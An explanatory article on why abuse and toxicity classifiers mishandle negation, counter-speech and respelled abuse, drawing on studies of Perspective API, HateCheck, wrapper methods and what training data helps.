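# How abuse classifiers handle negation, counter-speech and disguised abuse, and which training data helps

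## What a classifier learns from simple data

An abuse classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, usually a post or a comment, as abusive or not. Most classifiers first produce a score between 0 and 1, and whoever runs the program picks the threshold above which a text counts as abusive. Toxicity classifiers cover rude and hostile language in general, offensive-language classifiers cover insults and swearing, and hate speech classifiers have a narrower target. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for being part of it. Such groups are defined by characteristics such as race, religion, disability and sexual orientation, so an insult about a stranger's driving may be abuse without being hate speech.

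Social media companies and newspapers run abuse classifiers on what people post, either to remove text automatically or to send it to a human moderator. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has spent 2026 shifting this work from people to AI. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees complained to the *Guardian* that the new systems misread nuance and take down posts that should have stayed up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans. Researchers also use classifiers heavily. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study one free toxicity-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Social scientists used it to measure online discourse in 50 of the papers, developers used it to filter training text for language models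 in 29, and researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61. If a classifier scores a rebuttal of abuse as toxic, the rebuttal can therefore disappear from both a comment page and a chatbot's training data.

The oldest systems matched posts against lists of bad words, which caught open insults but missed sarcasm and coded language, according to *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025). Word-count models came next. They treat a post as a collection of words or short word sequences and learn a weight for each from posts that people have labelled. Fine-tuned transformers followed. A transformer is a neural network that represents each word using the words around it. BERT, the best-known transformer in this field, first learns to fill in blanks in a huge amount of ordinary text (pretraining) and then goes through a much smaller round of training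 on labelled posts (fine-tuning).

The newest kind of classifier is an instructed language model, which needs no labelled posts from its user. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents one that applies a developer's written policy when it classifies content. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that older, BERT-style models still lead on hate speech benchmarks, although some prompted language models are competitive.

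### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 posts, of which 100 are abusive. The counts are invented.

| | Labelled abusive | Labelled non-abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Non-abusive posts | 40 | 860 | 900 |

The false positive rate is the share of non-abusive posts that the classifier labels abusive (40 of 900, or 4.4%). The false negative rate is the share of abusive posts that it labels non-abusive (20 of 100, or 20%). Precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive (80 of 120, or 67%), and recall is the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags (80 of 100, or 80%). F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.73. The F1 for the non-abusive class, calculated the same way, is 0.97, and the macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.85. Accuracy is 94%, although a third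 of the flagged posts are not abusive.

Precision also depends on how rare abuse is. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022, and on average 0.7% were hateful. At the error rates in the table, a classifier run on 100,000 such tweets would catch 560 of the 700 hateful ones but also flag about 4,400 harmless ones, so its precision would drop from 67% to 11%. Real classifiers show a similar drop. Their average precision, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall, was 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random day. Rarity accounts for part of this, but Tonneau and colleagues also found that many of the highest-scoring neutral tweets mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, such as one asking which political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman.

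### What keyword search puts in and leaves out

The same rarity affects how teams collect training data. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so a team that labelled 10,000 random tweets would get about 10 to 300 abusive examples. Most teams therefore find posts to label by searching for words that tend to accompany abuse. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data*, reviewed 63 datasets and judged nearly all of them radically unrepresentative of the settings where people would use the classifiers.

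Wiegand and colleagues examined a Twitter collection that Waseem and Hovy had published in 2016 and that became the most used in the field. Waseem and Hovy had found its 16,165 tweets with 17 search terms, and many came from arguments about whether women should commentate on football. The word most strongly associated with the abusive label was "commentator", with "football" third and "announcer" fourth. In a collection closer to a random sample, the top words were swear words and slurs. Wiegand and colleagues then trained a word-based classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of the 500 abusive, but when the researchers read them, they found that at most 5% were.

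A model that works this way has learned a shortcut, a simple cue, often one word, that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes a text abusive. The usual test on a held-out set, meaning examples from the same source that researchers keep back from training, hardly exposes the shortcut because the football tweets are in that set too. When Wiegand and colleagues deleted 25 topic words from the collection, macro F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7, a loss too modest to raise concern. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning from the Worst* that the best published F1 on this collection had risen from 0.74 in 2016 to 0.93 in 2018. Some of that improvement surely came from models getting better at recognizing tweets about football.

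Classifiers learn a different shortcut from data collected by searching for slurs instead of topics. Davidson and colleagues built another popular dataset this way, and it has the highest concentration of slurs and profanity of the three datasets compared in *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022). Training on it encourages a classifier to treat the slur itself as the offence, regardless of who says it or why.

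Sentences that deny an insult, or quote it in order to object, are likely to be scarce under either kind of search. The nearest systematic count of negation comes from outside abuse detection. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, examined eight general language datasets and found negation in 0.8% to 16% of the sentences in seven of them, compared with 22.6% to 29.9% in general-purpose English. A reader could ignore most of these negations and still give the right answer, including 97.7% of those in one question-answering dataset. On that dataset, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored an F1 of 0.92 where the negation did not affect the answer and 0.67 where it did.

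### Two invented examples

In an invented set of 100 posts that all contain the word "disgusting", 95 are abusive and five deny or quote abuse ("[IDENTITY] are not disgusting", "He called [IDENTITY] disgusting and nobody objected"). A rule that labels every post with this word as abusive is 95% accurate overall but 0% accurate on the five posts that require reading the whole sentence. It also scores 95% on a held-out set with the same mixture. Because training works by reducing the average error, everything a model could learn beyond this rule could add at most five percentage points of accuracy.

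The second example, also invented, shows how a word-count model calculates the probability of abuse. The model adds a starting value, called the bias, to the weight of each word it finds, then converts the sum *z* into a probability with the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). Here the bias is −2, and the weights are +0.5 for the group term, +3 for "disgusting", +0.1 for "not" and 0 for every other word.

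- "[IDENTITY] are disgusting" sums to −2 + 0.5 + 3 = 1.5, a probability of 0.82.
- "[IDENTITY] are not disgusting" sums to 1.6, a probability of 0.83.

The denial scores slightly higher than the insult. "Not" has a weight near zero because it appears about as often in abusive posts as in harmless ones. A large negative weight wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also lower the score of "[IDENTITY] do not deserve to live". The model needs a separate feature for the pair "not disgusting". With a weight of −3.5 on that pair, the sum becomes −1.9 and the probability falls to 0.13. But the model can learn such a weight only from data that contains the pair, and it would need separate examples for "never disgusting" and "far from disgusting".

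### Why a transformer can know about "not" and still ignore it

A transformer doesn't need hand-made pairs, because its representation of "disgusting" already depends on the words nearby, but it may not use that information. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested BERT on sentences with a blank at the end. Its top prediction was "fly" for both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot". They then fine-tuned a BERT model to label simple statements true or false, using a made-up corpus with equal numbers of positive and negated sentences, and it classified unseen statements with 100% accuracy. Sentences of the form "x is not good" are far easier than real posts, but the result shows that this kind of network can learn to use "not" from labelled examples in which the word changes the correct answer.

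How many such examples a model needs depends on how much harder the right feature is to detect than the misleading one. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) set up tasks with a target feature, which determines the label, and a spurious feature, which only tends to accompany the target. They varied the share of counterexamples in the training data, where the spurious feature appears without the target and so points to the wrong label. When the two features were equally easy to extract from the input, a small network trained on number sequences made no errors even if only 0.1% of the data were counterexamples. When the target was much harder to extract, the network kept failing even with a large share of counterexamples. Tests with BERT and other pretrained models on grammar tasks supported the same account. In the first invented example,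 the word "disgusting" is the spurious feature, an actual attack is the target, and the five denials and quotations are the counterexamples. Spotting the word is much easier than working out that a speaker rejects it, so five counterexamples in a hundred may well be too few.

Larger models still mishandle negation. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open-weight language models on prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", each with one right and one wrong continuation. The models ranked the right one higher for 92% to 97% of the prompts without negation, but for only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, which is close to chance. In at least 95% of cases, the word "not" shifted the models' scores toward the right continuation, but often too weakly to change the answer. Attention components in the later layers, which pass information between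 words, strengthened the familiar association again, and switching them off raised accuracy on negated prompts to 64% to 69%. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested recent open and closed models and found that they repeated the original answer under negation in 37% to 71% of cases. Both studies used factual questions, so neither gives an error rate for abuse classifiers.

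### Swearing as a shortcut in 2026

Ye, Song and colleagues tested directly whether open language models take a related shortcut and mistake swearing for hate. They presented this work in *Profanity as a cue* in March 2026, at the annual meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing. An earlier study of sixteen language models, *Please note that I’m just an AI*, had reported that the models relied too heavily on profanity. Ye and colleagues sorted texts into four groups, hateful or harmless and with or without swearing, and asked each model only whether the text was hateful. The table gives accuracy in percent on REACT, a multilingual dataset with separate labels for hate and profanity, averaged over five sets of posts. The prompts contained no examples. The human row shows how often two annotators agreed. Llama Guard 3 is a model built for moderation.

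| | Hateful, no swearing | Hateful, swearing | Harmless, no swearing | Harmless, swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agreement | 92 | 95 | 96 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 81 | 98 | 92 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64 | 80 | 98 | 88 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 74 | 90 | 97 | 77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77 | 96 | 97 | 83 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58 | 80 | 97 | 77 |

The models are 16 to 24 points less accurate on hateful posts without swear words than on those with them, while human agreement is only three points lower. People also disagree more about harmless swearing, and two of the models match or beat the human agreement rate there, so the results in the right-hand column are not as bad as they look.

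Hateful posts without swearing may be subtler in other ways, so Ye and colleagues also edited the text itself, using sentences from HateCheck, a suite of short tests for hate speech classifiers. Masking the swear word in harmless sentences raised accuracy sharply, often close to the maximum. Masking it in hateful sentences lowered accuracy in every model, but this result is harder to interpret because the masked word was sometimes what made the sentence hateful. Adding an expletive to the end of harmless sentences lowered accuracy a lot, and more so in larger models. This result also calls for some caution, because a neutral remark about a group can sound hostile to human readers too when a curse follows it.

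Putting a few labelled examples in the prompt made Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B better at classifying hate without swearing but worse at classifying harmless swearing, because both became more likely to answer "hateful". Llama 3.1 rose from 57% to 84% on hate without swearing and fell from 92% to 82% on harmless swearing. Qwen 3 8B rose from 64% to 85% and fell from 88% to 72%. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and these percentages may not hold for the strongest models, but people can download and run these two as moderators today.

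### Negation, counter-speech and disguise

Judging posts by their words goes wrong in three situations. The first two, negated hate and counter-speech, produce false positives. Negated hate is a harmless sentence that denies a hateful one, such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die", which contains a group term and a violent verb but means the reverse of a threat. Counter-speech is a reply that opposes abuse, often by quoting or describing it. Recognizing it requires knowing whether words are being used to say something or mentioned in order to discuss them, which no single word reveals. One campaigner interviewed by Röttger and colleagues described the moderation system picking up posts by people who were "quoting someone, calling that person out".

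Disguising abuse produces false negatives. One form of disguise is obfuscation, which changes the spelling or wording of abuse so that people still understand it but a classifier misses it. Another is hostility expressed through irony or courteous argument. In the invented word-count model, respelling one word can be enough. If the model has no weight for a respelled "disgusting", the sum for the original insult falls from 1.5 to −1.5, and the probability of abuse falls from 0.82 to 0.18.

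## Google's Perspective API and the word "not"

In February 2017, Google's Jigsaw launched Perspective, the free toxicity-scoring service that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed. A publisher or researcher sends text to Jigsaw's servers through an API, which lets one program make requests of another, and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Rieder and Skop (2021) explain in *The fabrics of machine moderation* that the score estimates how likely a reader is to see the comment that way. It doesn't measure severity, so a mild insult that everybody recognizes can score higher than a vicious one that some readers miss.

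To get training labels, Jigsaw had workers on the crowdsourcing platform Crowdflower rate comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Some of the comments came from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. Jigsaw also built a separate set of models from 16 million moderated comments shared by The New York Times. Early work on Perspective treated a comment as an unordered bag of words, like the word-count model in the previous section. Later versions turned each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and fed these lists, in order, to a neural network.

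By February 2021, Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). The New York Times used the scores to decide which comments its moderators should see first and to approve those most likely to pass. The Portuguese publisher Cofina reported needing 60% less human moderation. FACEIT, a gaming platform, used the toxicity score to warn or ban players, who could then appeal to a human. Tech Brew (2023) also lists Reddit as a user. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because its models would always make some mistakes.

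### Nine insults with "not" added

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) found one such mistake in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. According to the University of Washington, they ran their tests on 24 February 2017, the day after Jigsaw put a demonstration site online. The site offered sample comments on climate change, Brexit and the US election. Hosseini and colleagues took nine insulting ones, inserted "not" to deny the insult, and scored them again. The table gives the scores, which the site displayed as percentages.

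| Sentence with "not" (some shortened) | Score without "not" | Score with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| If you think differently you're not an idiot | 84 | 73 |
| They're not stupid, it's getting warmer | 86 | 74 |
| They are not liberal idiots who are uneducated | 90 | 83 |
| not idiots. not backward thinking people. not nationalists. | 80 | 74 |
| They are not stupid and ignorant with no class | 91 | 84 |
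| It's not stupid and wrong | 89 | 83 |
| If they voted for Hilary they are not idiots | 90 | 81 |
| Anyone who voted for Trump is not a moron | 80 | 65 |
| Will not screw you trump supporters | 79 | 68 |

The scores fell by 6 to 15 points, and none ended below 65%. Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much. A threshold low enough to catch all nine insults also flags four of the denials, and one high enough to clear all nine denials catches only five of the insults.

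The word "not" had little effect on the scores. If Perspective had been a word-count model using the logistic function from the previous section, these drops would correspond to subtracting between 0.3 and 0.8 from the sum *z*, while lowering an insult's score from 90% to 50% would take a subtraction of 2.2. The smallest change came in the fourth sentence, where the researchers had added "not" four times and removed it once.

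The test was small, with only nine sentences, and nobody asked readers to rate the new versions. "They are not liberal idiots who are uneducated" still sounds hostile, and some readers might well call it toxic. But Perspective also gave a toxicity score of 81% to "If they voted for Hilary they are not idiots", which plainly defends the voters.

Hosseini and colleagues also found the opposite error, in which small misspellings and stray punctuation lowered the scores of the same insults to the level of harmless comments. CJ Adams, Jigsaw's product manager, welcomed the study and explained in Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017) that the model could detect only patterns similar to the toxic examples it had been trained on. This explains why it missed misspelled insults and also why it flagged negated ones, which still closely resemble those examples.

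### Deleting the negated phrase

One response is to edit the text before it reaches the classifier. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, proposed a filter that deletes negated insults. They took the 24 sample comments on Perspective's site that had scored above 60%, scored each word separately, and kept the words that scored above 50%. They then put "not", "no" or "don't" in front of each word to produce 23 phrases for the filter to remove, such as "not stupid" and "not a moron".

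"If they voted for Hilary they are NOT idiots" scored 86%. The score dropped to 25% when the filter cut the comment to "If they voted for Hilary they are", and to 24% when "clever" replaced the negated phrase, so the broken grammar made almost no difference. Most of the 24 negated comments fell below 50%. A few stayed above it because they contained words such as "dishonest" and "short-sighted", which Perspective began scoring as toxic after Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano drew up their list.

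The list came from the same 24 comments used to test the filter, so the filter's success on them is little evidence of how it would do on others. A moderator would have to extend the list for every new insult and every new way of negating one.

Retraining the classifier could make such lists unnecessary, and Jigsaw appears to have done some retraining. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano compared Perspective's scores from February and September 2017 and found that the original insults scored higher in September, while the negated versions tended to score lower. They took this as evidence that Jigsaw had refined the model's handling of negation, although the negated comments still scored above 50%. The Hilary sentence didn't fit the trend. It scored 81% in the earlier paper and 86% in theirs, where "NOT" was in capitals.

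Jigsaw documented its work on a related error much more fully. Early versions gave high scores to harmless comments containing words such as "gay", so Jigsaw added Wikipedia articles with those words to the training data to supply the non-toxic examples that the original comments lacked. The same remedy could work for "not". *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes Jigsaw's next model, a transformer that reads text byte by byte and was trained on 38 million labelled records. The published tests covered respelled words, emoji, mixed languages and identity terms, but not negation. Jigsaw first used this model for ten newly added languages and kept the older one for English.

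Later tests suggest that the problem persisted. According to the summary in *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), Perspective did better on HateCheck than the research models tested alongside it but was still weak on negation and counter-speech.

### Reversing the score

A more general method computes a new score instead of deleting words. In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) built a wrapper, a program that adjusts an existing classifier's input and output. They posted the paper as a preprint in February 2026 but had presented it at a conference in July 2023, so its results describe Perspective as it was by then. They began by retesting the first sentence in the table above. The insult now scored 95% and the denial 80%, a gap of 15 points, compared with 11 in the 2017 test.

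Their main method treats "not" as the NOT of formal logic, which turns true into false. It has five steps.

1. Expand contractions, so that "weren't" becomes "were not".
2. Use a grammar tool to find the words that each "not" applies to, and cut the comment into negated and other segments.
3. Ask Perspective for the toxicity score (TS) of each segment.
4. If a negated segment scores above 0.5, replace TS with 1 − TS.
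5. Average the segment scores, weighting each by its share of the comment's words.

The condition in step 4 keeps harmless phrases from getting high scores. Without it, the score for "not changing" would rise from 0.034 to 0.966. The procedure gives the following values for the full climate comment.

| Segment | Words | Perspective's score | Score after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is happening and it is | 7 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
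| not changing | 2 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| in our favor. If you think differently you are | 9 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| not an idiot | 3 | 0.932 | 0.068 |

The weighted average is (7 × 0.068 + 2 × 0.034 + 9 × 0.12 + 3 × 0.068) ÷ 21 = 0.087, far below the 0.80 that Perspective gave the whole comment.

Alexiou and Mertoguno also tried two simpler formulas. Adding up the adjusted scores without weights gives 0.29, although such a sum can exceed 1 in a longer comment. Averaging the original scores, with no reversal, gives 0.21. The paper reports these results inconsistently. Its text gives 0.107 for the full method, 0.198 for the plain sum and 0.333 for averaging alone, while its results table gives 0.107, 0.29 and 0.198 respectively. The recalculation supports the table, matching it exactly for the plain sum and to within 0.02 for the other two.

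Averaging alone therefore lowers this comment's score from 0.80 to 0.21, because "not an idiot" makes up only three of its 21 words. The reversal matters more in a short comment. If "You are" scores 0.05, an invented figure, averaging alone gives "You are not an idiot" a score of (2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.932) ÷ 5 = 0.58, which a threshold of 0.5 would still flag. With the reversal, the score is 0.06.

Another version avoids word counts. It uses Perspective to score the comment without "not", the insulting phrase alone, and the rest of the comment. It then finds the factor by which the sum of the two parts' scores must be multiplied to equal the score of the whole. Finally, it subtracts the phrase's score from 1 and applies the same factor to the new sum, so the reduction comes entirely from reversing the phrase's score. Without "not", the climate comment scores 0.952. If the phrase scores 0.932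 and the rest 0.12, the factor is 0.952 ÷ 1.052 = 0.905, and the new score is 0.905 × (0.12 + 0.068) = 0.17, the same as the published value.

Alexiou and Mertoguno's other approach replaces each negated word with an antonym. A program finds up to five antonyms per word, generates paraphrases of the resulting comments, and averages their toxicity scores. One version takes antonyms from a thesaurus, and another first works out which sense of the word the comment uses. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of negated words, so three negated words can produce up to 125 sentences before paraphrasing. Alexiou and Mertoguno skipped the paraphrasing in their larger tests to save time.

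For those tests, Alexiou and Mertoguno inserted "not" into comments from the public and private test sets of a Jigsaw competition. The table gives the percentage of comments that each method scored as non-toxic.

| Method | Public set (382 comments) | Private set (418 comments) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective alone | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reversal, plain sum | 58 | 59 |
| Reversal, word-count weights | 82 | 87 |
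| Reversal, estimated factor | 84 | 86 |
| Antonyms from a thesaurus | 42 | 40 |
| Antonyms chosen by word sense | 37 | 40 |

The antonym methods did worse partly because many swear words have no antonym.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

Perspective's 0.3% amounts to about one comment in each set. The figure is so low partly because Alexiou and Mertoguno negated the words that contributed most to a comment's toxicity, which they picked using a profanity filter and Perspective's own scores. The test therefore places "not" where Perspective is most likely to go wrong. It also favors the wrapper, which reverses only phrases that Perspective scores above 0.5. Perspective might do better, and the wrapper's advantage might be smaller, on denials that people write themselves about milder words.

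Some of the test comments may not be harmless. Alexiou and Mertoguno describe one in which the procedure negated "scumbags" and "rot" but left many other toxic words in place. The test treats every comment as harmless, so flagging this one counts as an error even though it may be correct.

A larger problem is that the test contains no comments labeled abusive. Accuracy is therefore just the share of comments that a method clears, so a program that never flags anything would score 100%. The two best methods have false positive rates of 13% to 18% on artificial denials, but the test can't measure their false negative rates.

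Alexiou and Mertoguno also dropped averaging alone before the larger tests, despite its good result on the climate comment, reasoning that it only redistributes the toxicity score. Including it would have shown how much of the 82% to 87% came from diluting a short insult in a long comment. The version with the estimated factor does about as well without word counts, so the reversal probably accounts for much of that result.

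### Hateful sentences that contain "not"

Abuse often contains negation too. The tests listed in *Checking HateCheck* (2022) include 140 hateful sentences of the form "[IDENTITY] lives do not matter". Alexiou and Mertoguno didn't test their wrapper on such sentences, but the result is largely predictable from its formula.

After step 4, no negated segment can score above 0.5, because any that started higher has been lowered below it. The final score is an average, so it can exceed 0.5 only if some segment outside the negation does. In "[IDENTITY] lives do not matter", the words outside the negation are "[IDENTITY] lives do". Unless Perspective scores that fragment above 0.5, the wrapper labels the sentence non-toxic.

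The wrapper would sometimes undo a correct decision. A 2017 Quartz article, copied in the AI Incident Database, lists some of Perspective's early scores, including 61% for a sentence of the form "[IDENTITY] are not human". A threshold of 0.5 would have flagged it. The wrapper would score "[IDENTITY] are" and "not human" separately, although the sentence is hateful only because of how the two parts combine. If the parts scored 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the average would be 0.25, which is below the threshold. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano's filter would leave the sentence unchanged because "not human" isn't on its list, so Perspective would still flag it.

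The wrapper can also miss ordinary insults. It lets a negation continue past commas and conjunctions, which makes sense for "not stupid or ignorant". But in "You are not welcome here, you idiot", the negated segment could run to the end of the sentence. If that segment scores 0.9 and "You are" scores 0.05, the wrapper returns (2 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.1) ÷ 7 = 0.09 for a direct insult. A better grammar tool might stop at the comma, but it wouldn't help with "[IDENTITY] are not human", where the program already identifies the negated words correctly.

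The reversal works when "not" cancels an insult, but it fails when "not" takes away something good, such as a person's humanity or right to live. Telling these cases apart requires judging the meaning of the whole sentence, which Perspective was supposed to do. If negation is as common in abusive comments as in ordinary English, the wrapper would recalculate the scores of a large share of them.

### The end of the service

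Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool like Perspective has declined. Jigsaw is not offering users direct help in moving to another service.

After that date, nobody will be able to repeat the experiments in this section on the original system. Repeating them exactly was already difficult because Jigsaw updated its models without letting users request an older version. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models. The number of prompts above the toxicity threshold fell by 49%. Rescoring the outputs of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark also changed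 the models' ranking. If a study took some scores from an older paper and computed others itself, the differences it reported may therefore have come from changes to Perspective rather than from the language models.

Perspective's errors can also outlast the service. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers used its scores as training labels for new classifiers and then judged them by how well they agreed with Perspective. If a classifier had learned from Perspective to flag "not an idiot", this evaluation would have counted the mistake as correct. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its competitions. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

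To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026. Their archive includes HateCheck, so researchers can still examine how the final version scored whole sentences with negations. They can't use the archive to test the wrapper, which also needs a score for every fragment. Someone with access could still collect those scores before the end of December, but Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February.

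## HateCheck: short tests for negation, counter-speech and spelling

The experiments on Perspective and "not" concentrated on denied insults. HateCheck also tests hateful sentences that contain "not". It is a suite of 29 functional tests, each a set of short examples that checks one ability, such as recognizing that "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" is harmless. The method comes from software engineering, where testers check a program's outputs on chosen inputs without looking at its code.

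### Building the suite

To decide what to test, Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs that deal with online hate. Most of the NGOs monitor and report hate, and most of the interviewees had experienced it themselves. Röttger and colleagues asked them, among other things, what moderation systems get wrong. They used the answers and the literature to list 59 abilities, then kept only those they could test with a single English text and a clear correct label, which ruled out humour.

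Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, including insults, threats, slurs and respelled abuse. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that differ as little as possible from hateful ones. For example, "I love [IDENTITY]" is paired with "I hate [IDENTITY]". Other harmless sentences quote a hateful phrase or negate it.

Most sentences come from templates with a gap for a group's name or a slur. The groups are women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators labelled every sentence, and for 99.4% of the sentences at least four of them agreed with the intended label. Röttger and colleagues dropped the other 22 sentences. They also dropped all other sentences from the same templates, to keep the number of examples equal across groups. The final suite has 3,728 sentences, of which 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 harmless.

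The suite is less varied than its size suggests because it uses templates. The 133 sentences of negated hate work out to 19 templates, each filled in for seven groups. A classifier that misreads one template for every group loses about five percentage points on that test.

### Scores of four classifiers

Röttger and colleagues ran the suite on two research models and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. Both research models were BERT, one fine-tuned on the tweets of Davidson and colleagues and the other on about 100,000 tweets from a dataset by Founta and colleagues. Only 5% to 6% of the tweets in each dataset are labelled hateful, so they gave those tweets extra weight in training. For Perspective, they used the score for attacks on a person's identity, with a threshold of 50%, because it is closer to hate speech than the general toxicity score. SiftNinja, from the company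 Two Hat, grades hate as mild, bad or severe, and they counted all three grades as hateful. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Test | Correct label | Sentences | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful negation, "[IDENTITY] lives do not matter" (F14) | Hateful | 140 | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
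| Negated hate, "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" (F15) | Harmless | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate (F20) | Harmless | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate (F21) | Harmless | 141 | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Swapped letters (F25) | Hateful | 133 | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Missing letters (F26) | Hateful | 140 | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
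| Missing spaces between words (F27) | Hateful | 141 | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| Added spaces within words (F28) | Hateful | 173 | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Digits in place of letters (F29) | Hateful | 173 | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |

The first two rows mean little separately. Perspective flagged 96.4% of the hateful negations, but it also flagged 96.2% of the harmless sentences, which is why it scored only 3.8% on negated hate. Its high score on hateful negation therefore doesn't show that it can handle "not", since it hardly distinguished between the two groups. SiftNinja had the opposite bias: it scored 96.2% on negated hate because it flagged almost nothing, and it missed nearly all the hateful negations.

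A classifier that always gives the same answer, whichever answer it is, averages 50% across the two scores. Perspective and SiftNinja both average 50%, the BERT model trained on Davidson's tweets averages 49%, and the one trained on Founta's averages 36%, so none of the four shows any sign of using negation correctly.

Ignoring "not" and "no" would explain Perspective's failure on negated hate, because "[IDENTITY] deserves to die" is hateful. It would not fully explain the high score on hateful negation. Without "not", that example becomes "[IDENTITY] lives do matter", which is supportive, and Perspective flagged only 46% of the positive statements about groups elsewhere in the suite. Perhaps a negative word near a group's name raised the toxicity score by itself.

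Perspective and the BERT models flagged between 67% and 84% of the counter-speech. SiftNinja flagged only about 20%, which gave it scores of almost 80%, but it also flagged only 9% of the hateful sentences across the whole suite. It was therefore more than twice as likely to flag a sentence that condemned hate as one that expressed it.

Respelling hurt the BERT models most. The one trained on Davidson's tweets caught 89% of plain statements such as "I hate [IDENTITY]" but only 44% to 70% of the respelled sentences. BERT splits text into words and word fragments from a fixed list, so a respelled word becomes a string of fragments that rarely appeared together in its training data. Perspective caught 99% of the plain statements and between 68% and 89% of the respelled sentences. All three models scored lowest on sentences with digits or added spaces.

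These weaknesses were hard to see in the usual evaluation on held-out tweets, where the BERT models had macro F1 scores of 70.8 and 70.3. Macro F1 on HateCheck, recalculated from the published accuracies, is about 56 for each BERT model and about 70 for Perspective. A program that labelled every HateCheck sentence hateful would be right 68.8% of the time, more often than either BERT model (63.2% and 60.2%).

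Accuracy on the templated sentences also varied by target group. The model trained on Davidson's tweets correctly classified 35% of the sentences about women and 69% to 74% of the same sentences about each other group. The model trained on Founta's tweets was least accurate on sentences about disabled people, at 37%. Both models have the same architecture, so the difference between them probably comes from their training data.

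### Training on the tests

Röttger and colleagues suggested training classifiers on more examples of the negated hate and counter-speech they get wrong, but a classifier may learn the test templates instead of how to handle negation or counter-speech in general. For *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth fine-tuned BERT models on the Davidson or Founta tweets and then on part of HateCheck. In each run they withheld a single test, every sentence about one group, or a whole class of related tests, such as both negation tests, and then measured accuracy on the withheld sentences.

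Accuracy rose sharply on new sentences from tests that the models had trained on, as expected, since many share a template. It also rose on withheld groups and, less so, on withheld tests. It did not improve when a whole class of tests was withheld. Training on counter-speech and respelled abuse therefore did little to teach the models negation, at least on average.

The gain on withheld tests is also an average, so it doesn't show how models trained on hateful sentences containing negation did on sentences that negate a hateful statement. Such a model might learn that "not" can change a sentence's meaning, but it might equally learn that "not" is a sign of hate.

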